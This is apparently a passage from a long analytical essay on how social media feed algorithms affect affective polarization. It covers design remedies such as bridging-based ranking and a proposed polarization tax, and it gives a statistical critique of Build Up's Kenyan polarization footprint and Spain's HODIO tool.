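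A later experiment suggests a more specific explanation. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned users to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. Nearly 5,000 people in the United States took part, according to Bocconi University's *Does X's Algorithm Push Politics Right*. Switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and made opinions more conservative. Gauthier and colleagues report, for example, that users became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one didn't reverse the effect, because people kept following accounts they had found through the algorithm, according to University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA*. Turning an algorithm off may therefore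 reveal little about its earlier effects. The experiment doesn't confirm Puig Larrauri's account, though, because the feeds changed opinions on issues without changing affective polarization.

Two other experiments did change affective polarization. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues studied 1,256 X users in the summer before the 2024 US election. *Science* published the study in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. Participants installed a browser extension that rearranged their feeds for the last seven days of the ten-day experiment. An AI model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic behavior.

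People who saw fewer of these posts rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale than a control group did, while those who saw more rated it 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues estimate that each change equals about three years of the long-term trend in the United States. However, the warming could plausibly have been anything from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees.

Stray and colleagues ran a larger and longer test with 9,386 people on Facebook, X and Reddit. Over six months, from before the 2024 election until after the inauguration, they compared five alternative algorithms with the platforms' own. Together, the alternatives reduced an index of affective polarization by about 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt toward their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 degrees. The effect was small, and the researchers found no change in empathy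 for the other side or in support for partisan violence, which matters most to a peacebuilder. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

These results make it hard to argue that feeds don't influence how people feel about opponents. But they support only part of the mechanism. A browser extension changes what one person reads, but not what a radio station or a politician gains by writing an angry post. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform changed its algorithm for everyone, partly because creators would adapt, but nobody has shown this. All the participants were in the United States, where the hostile groups are mostly two political parties, so the effect could be larger or smaller in Kenya or Sudan.

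In an exploratory analysis, Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. On that evidence, ranking by engagement would promote political posts in general without favoring hostile ones. Other studies cited in the Knight essay find that attacks on the other side get more engagement, so the result may depend on the platform and on how researchers define a hostile post.

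### Changing the design

Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri want platforms to give less weight to comments, shares and time spent when they rank posts on sensitive topics. People may comment on a post because it disgusts them, or watch a frightening video to the end without endorsing it. The three also want platforms to collect better signals. In one laboratory experiment, people were more willing to click "respect" than "like" on something they disagreed with. A "respect" button could help an algorithm find posts that people on both sides of a divide value.

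This approach can address posts that moderators can't reasonably remove. Iyer worked on a case in Ethiopia in which posts saying that the opposition figure Jawar Mohammed was about to be arrested reportedly triggered violence. In many places, a warning like that deserves protection. Iyer would treat the prominence of such content as a "bug" for engineers to fix. But engineers first have to identify the topics on which engagement is dangerous. The remedy may work worst in the countries that need it most because, as Iyer acknowledges, software for recognizing political content is limited by how well it handles language and culture.

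The essay also recommends limits on mass broadcasting. New users would have to earn some trust before they could reach large numbers of strangers. WhatsApp has already reduced the number of groups to which a user can forward a message at once, and the essay credits this with a dramatic reduction in the spread of inflammatory rumors. However, such limits also slow down true warnings and important reports from unknown activists.

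Their most ambitious proposal is bridging-based ranking, which rewards posts that connect opposed groups. Aviv Ovadya and Luke Thorburn set out the idea in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Bridging Systems*. Suppose equal numbers of farmers and herders rate two posts. The first wins approval from 95% of farmers and 30% of herders, and the second from 60% of each group. Ranking by total approval puts the first post on top, but a simple bridging rule that ranks each post by its approval in the less enthusiastic group puts the second on top. X uses a more complicated version for Community Notes, in which users write corrections to misleading posts. A note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree are likely to find it helpful.

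Thorburn describes the limits of bridging in the magazine issue that ICIP published with Build Up. Vague statements do well because few people object to them. Bridging also can't promote common ground that nobody has written down. Under 10% of Community Notes ever appear. Bridging works better when organizers prepare people to take part. In online dialogues run by the Alliance for Middle East Peace, Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders agreed on five demands that each had over 90% support on both sides. But as peacebuilders, they were more likely to agree than most Israelis and Palestinians.

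The large 2026 experiment gives bridging only modest support. Only two of the five algorithms significantly reduced polarization when tested separately. One promoted bridging posts while demoting toxic ones, and the other added news from credible sources. The algorithm that promoted posts likely to appeal to both Republicans and Democrats, the closest to the farmers-and-herders example, had no significant effect. Each algorithm had only about 1,400 users, so Stray and colleagues could easily have missed a small effect.

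Bridging can also be unfair to minorities. Thorburn and Ovadya ask whether it might amplify mainstream views at their expense. If most people in a country reject a minority's demand for equal treatment, a bridging algorithm will rank that demand low, however just it is. Hendrix makes a similar objection to depolarization. A platform could reduce the risk by using bridging for only part of the feed.

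Finally, the essay asks platforms to promote the programs of peacebuilders who work on them and to give the peacebuilders' software access to the platforms. In The Commons, Build Up had already run into the platforms' limits on outside software.

### The third side

Most of these proposals concern the people who post and the algorithms that rank their posts. In *Towards a third side on social media*, Hawke and Puig Larrauri (2025) focus on everyone else. They take the term from William Ury, a writer on negotiation, who argued that every conflict has a third side, the surrounding community. Opponents seldom make peace through their own emotional efforts alone. Relatives, neighbors and colleagues put pressure on them, give them reasons to stop and offer them ways out.

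Hawke and Puig Larrauri argue that platform policies neglect this because they treat a conflict as a fight between two parties, driven mainly by individuals. When two men trade insults about land in a Facebook group, for example, a moderator checks whether either has broken a rule. Hundreds of people may be reading, and most of them may dislike the insults, but because they say nothing, they appear to approve.

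The paper proposes giving the third side a place in individual action, platform design and policy. A user might do what the facilitators in The Commons did and ask one of the men a question. A designer might make calm replies easier to find, and a regulator might ask whether a platform helps or hinders a community in setting its own norms. The idea fills a gap in moderation, but it depends on a community that wants peace. In a town split between two ethnic groups, bystanders may be cheering the conflict on. People who step in may also become targets, especially women, who already face much of the harassment online.

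### A tax on polarization

Companies have little reason to adopt these changes if doing so costs them money, so Puig Larrauri proposes taxing polarization as governments tax carbon. She considers polarization a negative externality, a harm to people who did not choose the activity that causes it, such as those who never use Facebook but still have to live in a more divided society.

Suppose a new ranking algorithm would cost a platform $10 million a year in lost advertising and spare society $50 million of harm. Without such a tax, the company loses money by making the change. If the tax makes it pay for the harm, it saves $40 million by making the change. The government doesn't need to prescribe an algorithm, and the company can look for the cheapest way to reduce its bill.

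Puig Larrauri considers five things a government could tax. She wrote her paper as part of a project with Ashoka and Gemma Galdon Clavell of the organization Eticas. Eticas examined three of the five in separate reports, and Ashoka's *Data Economy Lab* describes the taxes Eticas explored.

| What to tax | How the tax could work | Main difficulty or verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Polarization footprint | Companies pay according to the polarization measured on their platforms | Needs an agreed measure |
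| Very large databases | The rate rises as a company holds more personal data | Also taxes useful recommendations |
| Data centers | A property tax | Inadequate against polarization |
| Data processes | An environmental tax | Inadequate against polarization |
| Data brokerage | A sales tax on trade in personal data | Inadequate against polarization |

Only the footprint would tax polarization directly, and the other four options are proxies. Build Up's summary of the paper mentions two rejected proxies without naming them, but in the ICTworks article, Puig Larrauri finds all three options that Eticas studied inadequate, though she thinks they might help with other problems, such as pollution or invasions of privacy. That leaves the footprint and the database tax. The database tax would need research on whether holding more data leads to more polarization.

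Puig Larrauri writes that companies are unlikely to accept changes that limit engagement, but Facebook did accept one for political content. Piccardi and colleagues found no measurable loss of engagement on X, and in the larger experiment daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. If a less divisive feed has so little effect on engagement, a small tax might be enough to get companies to adopt one. But profit would then be a weaker explanation of why they haven't already done so.

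The most serious difficulty is measuring polarization. The signs of hostility differ between Nairobi and Belfast, while a ton of carbon dioxide is the same everywhere. Polarization also rises for reasons unrelated to platforms, such as an election. One reader of the article, Mark Mutahi, objected that governments should tax "the polarizer" rather than the platform. Justice Everywhere's *'Polluter Pays'*, which proposes a similar levy on amplification, gives a good reply: users can't control what goes viral. But a fair tax would then have to cover only the polarization that a platform adds, which is much harder to measure than the total.

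A tax would also give companies a strong reason to improve their score by any means. Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri themselves warn against making an imperfect metric a strong objective for an algorithm. In *No Such Thing as Free Brain Time*, Belgroun, Michel and Gandon (2025) propose taxing the capture of attention instead. Screen time is easier to measure than hostility, but taxing it would penalize a cooking video as much as a call to violence.

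Puig Larrauri answers the free-speech objection by arguing that a footprint can measure design without measuring speech. In the interview republished by YouMeWe, she suggests measuring whether members of a group see only certain kinds of content. But that would measure filter bubbles, which, in her Knight essay, she considers a weak cause of polarization. A measure of hostility would have to consider what people write. The tax would still be less intrusive than removal, since no post would become illegal and a company could rearrange feeds, as Piccardi and colleagues did. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern Global News that they had avoided removing posts because of concerns about censorship. But a company might find it cheapest to hide all political content, including protest.

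Somebody also has to decide what counts as polarization. The Knight essay leaves this to society and recommends public metrics agreed with people outside the companies. But a government would probably write the tax law, and some governments would classify their critics as divisive. Puig Larrauri acknowledges this risk in her introduction to the ICIP issue, where she describes an article on activism in East Africa as a warning that regulation can mean repression. An independent body could set the measure, but its independence would often be hardest to protect in the countries where this matters most.

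Companies might also pass the cost on by raising advertising prices, charging users or leaving small markets. This would hurt small businesses that depend on cheap advertising. The tax would still serve its purpose as long as a company could pay less by changing its algorithm, and a government could return the revenue to the public. The objection is stronger against a tax on databases, because a company could reduce its bill by making recommendations worse without making them less divisive.

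Puig Larrauri presented the tax as the start of a debate and proposed testing ways to measure polarization before designing a tax around them. The white papers won a prize from the Omidyar Network, and the prize led to Build Up's work on the polarization footprint.

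## Measuring polarization on five platforms in Kenya

Taxing polarization requires a way to measure it. In 2025 Build Up tried to do this in Kenya by ranking Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X on the affective polarization in users' feeds, which it calls the polarization footprint. *Polarization Footprint Method* (Puig Larrauri, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) explains the procedure, and Build Up's *The Kenya Polarization Footprint* gives the results. Stray and Iyer, who co-wrote the Knight essay with Puig Larrauri, commented on the method.

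### Collecting the feeds

Build Up advertised on all five platforms and aimed for 5,000 complete responses, 1,000 from each. It set quotas for age, gender and province, and monitored education, ethnicity and religion. Participants earned 1,000 Kenyan shillings (about $8) for roughly 20 minutes.

Participants first answered a survey about their experience of social media. Then they installed an Android app and used it to log in to the platform where they had clicked the advertisement. The app collected the first 100 posts in their feed and up to 100 comments on each post, but no private messages. The study's main strength is that Build Up could see what each platform showed participants, which researchers can't learn by searching public posts.

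Build Up describes the participants as representing the Kenyan population, but it set its quotas for Kenyans who are online and recruited only Android users. It says it contacted 5,000 people, and Ashoka's *The Polarization Footprint* reports that more than 4,500 were surveyed. Each person shared a feed from only one platform, so comparing X with Facebook also means comparing two different groups of people.

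### The three scores

The attitude polarization score is the percentage of posts and comments that contain demeaning or violent language. This includes negative stereotypes, dehumanization, treating one person as if they represented a whole group, blaming a group for society's problems, and calls to violence. Eight trained annotators labelled 9,773 randomly chosen posts and comments as definitely, potentially or not polarizing. Three of them read each item, and if any of the three thought it was polarizing, all eight labelled it.

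Each item received its most common label, or the milder one in a tie. If three annotators chose "definitely", two chose "potentially" and three chose "not", the item would count as not polarizing, even though five of the eight had considered it at least potentially polarizing. Annotators also chose "not" when they lacked the context to understand an item. But the score includes items labelled "potentially polarizing", such as those calling one person a dog or saying that a particular tribe is smart, so it isn't cautious in every respect.

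The norm polarization score measures how often nobody objects to language that shows attitude polarization. Build Up trained a classifier on the labelled items and used it to search the whole collection for threads (posts and the comments under them) that contained such language. Two experts read about 200 of these threads per platform, and the score is the percentage in which no comment challenged the language. An appeal for calm counts as a challenge. So does criticizing the writer, unless the critic demeans a group in return.

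The interaction polarization score measures how far users' feeds are fragmented into separate clusters. Build Up took the 100 accounts that appeared in the most feeds on each platform and calculated their total correlation:

total correlation = H(A₁) + H(A₂) + … + H(A₁₀₀) − H(A₁, A₂, …, A₁₀₀)

Each A records whether a randomly chosen participant saw a particular account. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The formula adds up the uncertainty about each account separately and subtracts the uncertainty about all of them together. The result is high if knowing that someone saw one account makes it easier to guess which others they saw.

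Suppose there are only two accounts, a farmers' radio station and a herders' radio station, and each appears in half of all feeds. The uncertainty about each one is 1 bit, like a coin toss, so the separate entropies add up to 2 bits. If seeing one station is unrelated to seeing the other, the joint entropy is also 2 bits and the score is 0. If everyone sees exactly one of the two stations, whether a feed includes one determines whether it includes the other, so the joint entropy is 1 bit and the score is 1.

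The score would also be 1 if half the users saw both stations and the other half saw neither. That could just mean some people follow the news and others don't, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean users have split into opposing camps.

Finally, Build Up ranks the platforms on each score and adds up the ranks. A low total is good.

| Platform | Attitude (% of items) | Norm (% of threads) | Interaction (total correlation) | Ranks added, in the same order | Footprint ranking |
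|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 0.52 | 74.58 | 26.90 | 2 + 3 + 1 = 6 | 1 |
| Instagram | 0.36 | 77.66 | 31.64 | 1 + 4 + 2 = 7 | 2 |
| TikTok | 0.53 | 73.60 | 35.04 | 3 + 2 + 3 = 8 | 3 |
| YouTube | 0.62 | 66.04 | 48.94 | 4 + 1 + 4 = 9 | 4 |
| X | 3.83 | 83.02 | 62.48 | 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 | 5 |

Polarizing language was rare on all five platforms, but it was about six to eleven times as common on X as on the others. On each platform, nobody challenged it in most of the threads where it appeared.

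### How much the ranking depends on chance

The calculations in this part are not Build Up's, but they use its published figures.

Build Up's 95% confidence intervals for the attitude scores run from 0.17% to 0.73% for Instagram, 0.28% to 0.95% for Facebook, 0.29% to 0.97% for TikTok and 0.35% to 1.08% for YouTube. All four intervals overlap, so the study doesn't show which of these platforms has the least polarizing language.

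The scores depend on very few items. If Build Up had divided the 9,773 items evenly, each platform would have had about 1,955, and a score of 0.52% would represent about ten of them. Working back from the confidence intervals also gives about ten polarizing items each on Facebook and TikTok, with seven on Instagram, twelve on YouTube and 75 on X. Facebook probably ranked ahead of TikTok only because annotators had labelled slightly more of its posts and comments in total.

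One more polarizing item on Facebook would have swapped the two platforms' attitude ranks. Facebook, Instagram and TikTok would then have tied at 7. Three fewer polarizing items on YouTube would have moved it from fourth place to a tie for first with Facebook and Instagram. Build Up would have to label roughly 90,000 items from each platform to reliably distinguish a rate of 0.52% from one of 0.62%.

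The norm scores are also imprecise. With 200 threads per platform, the margin of error is about six percentage points in either direction, while Facebook and TikTok differ by only one point. Build Up trained the classifier that found the threads on 30% of the labelled items, which would have included only about 34 polarizing ones, mostly from X. Annotators could discard threads it had flagged by mistake, but they couldn't recover the ones it had missed.

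The interaction score may have a more basic problem. Puig Larrauri and colleagues don't explain how they estimated the joint entropy, which is difficult with 100 accounts and only about 1,000 people. If they counted the combinations of accounts that appeared in participants' feeds, there could be at most about 1,000 combinations, and the joint entropy could be no more than about 10 bits. But the scores for X and Facebook are more than 35 points apart, so most of that gap would have to come from the entropies of the individual accounts, which depend only on how many people saw each one.

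On that assumption, and if the top accounts on each platform were about equally popular, a typical top account appeared in at least 15% of feeds on X and at most 7% on Facebook. X would then have scored high because its users had more accounts in common, which is almost the opposite of fragmentation. Build Up may have used a better estimate, but it needs to publish the details before anyone can rely on this score.

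None of this changes X's last place. The interval for its attitude score, 3.07% to 4.78%, is far above the other platforms' intervals. Even if the interaction ranks were reversed, X would total 11 and still come last, while Facebook would total 10 and fall from first to fourth.

Puig Larrauri and colleagues planned several checks, such as settling disagreements between annotators in a different way and recalculating the scores for different demographic groups. They also planned to calculate confidence intervals for all three scores. Build Up's results report includes only the intervals for attitude polarization.

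### "Up to 21 minutes a day"

The study's best-known figure is that Kenyans may spend up to 21 minutes a day looking at polarizing content. Build Up compares this to breathing car exhaust or being shouted at for the same length of time.

The calculation starts from a survey by the polling company GeoPoll, in which 55% of Kenyans spent between three and nine hours a day on social media. Someone who spent nine hours a day on X would see about 21 minutes of polarizing content, or 3.83% of that time. The same amount of time on Facebook would include about three minutes of it. At three hours a day, the figure for X falls to about seven minutes.

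Build Up states the condition and warns beside its table that people move between platforms. Ashoka omits the condition and writes that an average Kenyan spends up to 21 minutes a day reading polarizing content. Tech and Social Cohesion's *How Polarizing Is Your Feed?*, by the peacebuilder Lena Slachmuijlder, keeps the reference to X but omits the nine hours. It also wrongly lists YouTube, which had the most challenges, among the platforms where they are especially rare.

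Build Up argues that its figure is probably too low, because people are likely to spend longer on emotional posts. That's reasonable, but the figure could also be too high. The labelled items include comments, which people don't see if they scroll through a feed without opening them. If polarizing comments are concentrated under a few popular posts, the share of threads that contain any could also be lower than the share of items that are polarizing.

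### What the footprint leaves out

Annotators read the titles, descriptions and comments of videos on YouTube and TikTok, but didn't classify the videos themselves. A video of a preacher calling a neighboring community vermin would count as harmless if its title and description were polite.

Puig Larrauri and colleagues reply that, in Build Up's experience, attitude polarization is more common in comments than in posts, and that they aim only to establish a defensible minimum. This is a good answer for anyone who wants to know whether a platform has a problem, but a less convincing defense of the ranking. Leaving out video probably lowers the scores of TikTok and YouTube more than that of X, and a platform with a lower minimum may still have more polarization in total, so X's last place is secure only for text.

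The study also has no comparison feed. X may score badly because its ranking algorithm promotes hostility, because people who enjoy political arguments prefer X, or because its users follow angrier accounts. To separate these causes, Build Up would have to compare each person's feed with the one they would have seen under a different algorithm, such as a chronological one. Piccardi and colleagues did something similar when they rearranged feeds on X. Build Up writes that people who scroll through X are "most likely to become polarized", but it measured the content of their feeds at one time, not whether their attitudes changed.

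The survey provides a partial check. It asked whether people had had a negative experience on each platform in the past four weeks, and whether they had seen content that was "bad for the world". It also asked how warmly they felt, on a scale from 0 to 10, toward people who shared their party, religion or ethnicity and toward people who did not.

On every platform except YouTube, more than 30% of users reported a negative experience. Users' answers match the footprint for X but not for Facebook or YouTube. Facebook has the best footprint, yet its users and X's reported more affective polarization than users of the other platforms. YouTube ranks fourth on the footprint but had the fewest people reporting negative experiences.

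Build Up acknowledges the mismatch and plans to investigate it. The mismatch may be easier to explain for YouTube, whose users can notice an insult but can hardly tell whether their feed differs from everyone else's. The results for Facebook are more worrying. People may bring their hostility to Facebook from elsewhere, or the footprint may miss something there, such as hostile images. For now, the survey does not support ranking Facebook first.

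### The Digital Services Act

Build Up wants regulators in the European Union to use the footprint. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU must each year assess and reduce the systemic risks they create, including harm to public debate, elections and public security. Banim (2025), in *Very Large Online Platforms*, argues on behalf of Build Up that affective polarization contributes to these risks and that the footprint can measure it.

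Banim suggests several uses for the polarization footprint. Auditors and researchers could measure it in different EU countries, and engineers could try to reduce it when they redesign a platform. Companies could sign a code of conduct on polarization. The European Commission could consider the footprint when it sets fines, and users could see it on a label like the one that shows how much electricity a refrigerator uses. Public bodies could promise to make less use of platforms that score badly. He also suggests basing Puig Larrauri's proposed tax on the footprint.

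The footprint is better suited to starting an investigation than to setting a fine or a tax. A regulator who wants to penalize a company's design needs evidence about that design, and the Kenyan study can't separate the effects of design from those of user behavior. The DSA may help, because it lets approved researchers request internal data from platforms. But Banim admits that researchers still struggle to get data in time, and that the first published audits under the law lacked detail.

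Another problem with adding ranks is that the footprints only show how the platforms compare with one another. The five totals always add up to 45, and if every platform halved the polarizing language in its feeds, no footprint would change. A platform's rank could also improve only because a competitor got worse. A factory's carbon footprint, by contrast, falls when it burns less coal, whatever other factories do. Regulators would learn more from tracking the three separate scores over time.

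Banim writes that Build Up adds the scores themselves, which contradicts the published method. Adding them would put TikTok ahead of Instagram. Attitude polarization would also have almost no effect on the total, because its scores are all below 4 while the others run from about 27 to 83. Companies would need to know which formula applied before they could agree to be taxed on it.

### Kenya and Spain

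In Kenya, Build Up works with the National Coalition on Freedom of Expression and Content Moderation (FECoMo). According to Ashoka, the coalition is bringing the footprint into policy discussions and leading talks with platforms, starting with TikTok. Ashoka reports no agreement or platform change so far.

Rachel Olpengs, FECoMo's lead coordinator, endorses the study in Build Up's report and partly blames "super users" for the harm. Build Up similarly suggests that people who spend more than twelve hours a day on social media often drive division. This may be true, but none of the three scores measures who writes the polarizing posts.

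Build Up's partners don't always describe the footprint the way it does. Ashoka defines attitude polarization as "widening ideological divides", which is closer to the issue-based polarization that Build Up deliberately leaves out. A politician who relied on Ashoka's definition might conclude that a platform is dangerous because its users disagree a lot.

Ashoka wants to repeat the study in four more places within two years. It also reports that the Spanish prime minister's office invited Build Up to advise on a "hate and polarization footprint". Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez announced a tool of that name, abbreviated in Spanish as HODIO, on 11 March 2026. In *Intervención del Presidente del Gobierno en la inauguración del I Foro*, Sánchez (2026) compares it to a carbon footprint and promises to publish the results, so that everyone can see who curbs hate and who profits from it. He doesn't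 mention Build Up, so the evidence for its role in the project is Ashoka's report.

HODIO covers the same five platforms as the Kenyan study and, like it, combines statistics with expert review, according to Serra (2026), in *HODIO launch does not name catalanophobia category*. The government plans to publish a ranking every six months that measures how common hate speech is and how far it spreads, but it has not announced a score for unchallenged hostility or fragmented feeds. HODIO will use only public content, whereas Build Up collected what individual users saw. Euronews (2026) reports that the tool is meant to evaluate how algorithms affect polarization, which will be difficult without access to people's feeds.

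The policies around HODIO also differ from what Puig Larrauri recommends. Sánchez says government pressure raised platforms' removal rate for detected hateful content from 22% to about 51% within a few months, and he calls even the higher rate insufficient. He wants to hold executives criminally liable if they fail to remove illegal posts, and to make algorithmic amplification a crime. The proposed crime concerns platform design, as Puig Larrauri's proposals do, but she favors incentives such as a tax.

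HODIO's independence is a concern too. OBERAXE, the government's observatory on racism and xenophobia, will run it as part of the ministry responsible for migration. In the speech that launched the tool, Sánchez said hate has no single ideology but is the main electoral asset of some groups in Spain today. He also said the tool targets dehumanizing messages, not uncomfortable opinions. Even if OBERAXE applies that distinction fairly, his opponents have a reason to doubt that it will.

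In June, three months after the announcement, *El Gobierno realiza estudios de viabilidad y busca talento para el diseño* (Europa Press, 2026) reported that the government was still working on the design, carrying out feasibility studies and looking for experts. In November, *Los mensajes de odio en redes bajan un 33 % en octubre* (Zahinos González, 2026) reported that OBERAXE had recorded 64,625 items of hate speech in October, a third fewer than the month before. That figure comes from the observatory's existing monitoring, and the government does not appear to have published a HODIO ranking yet.
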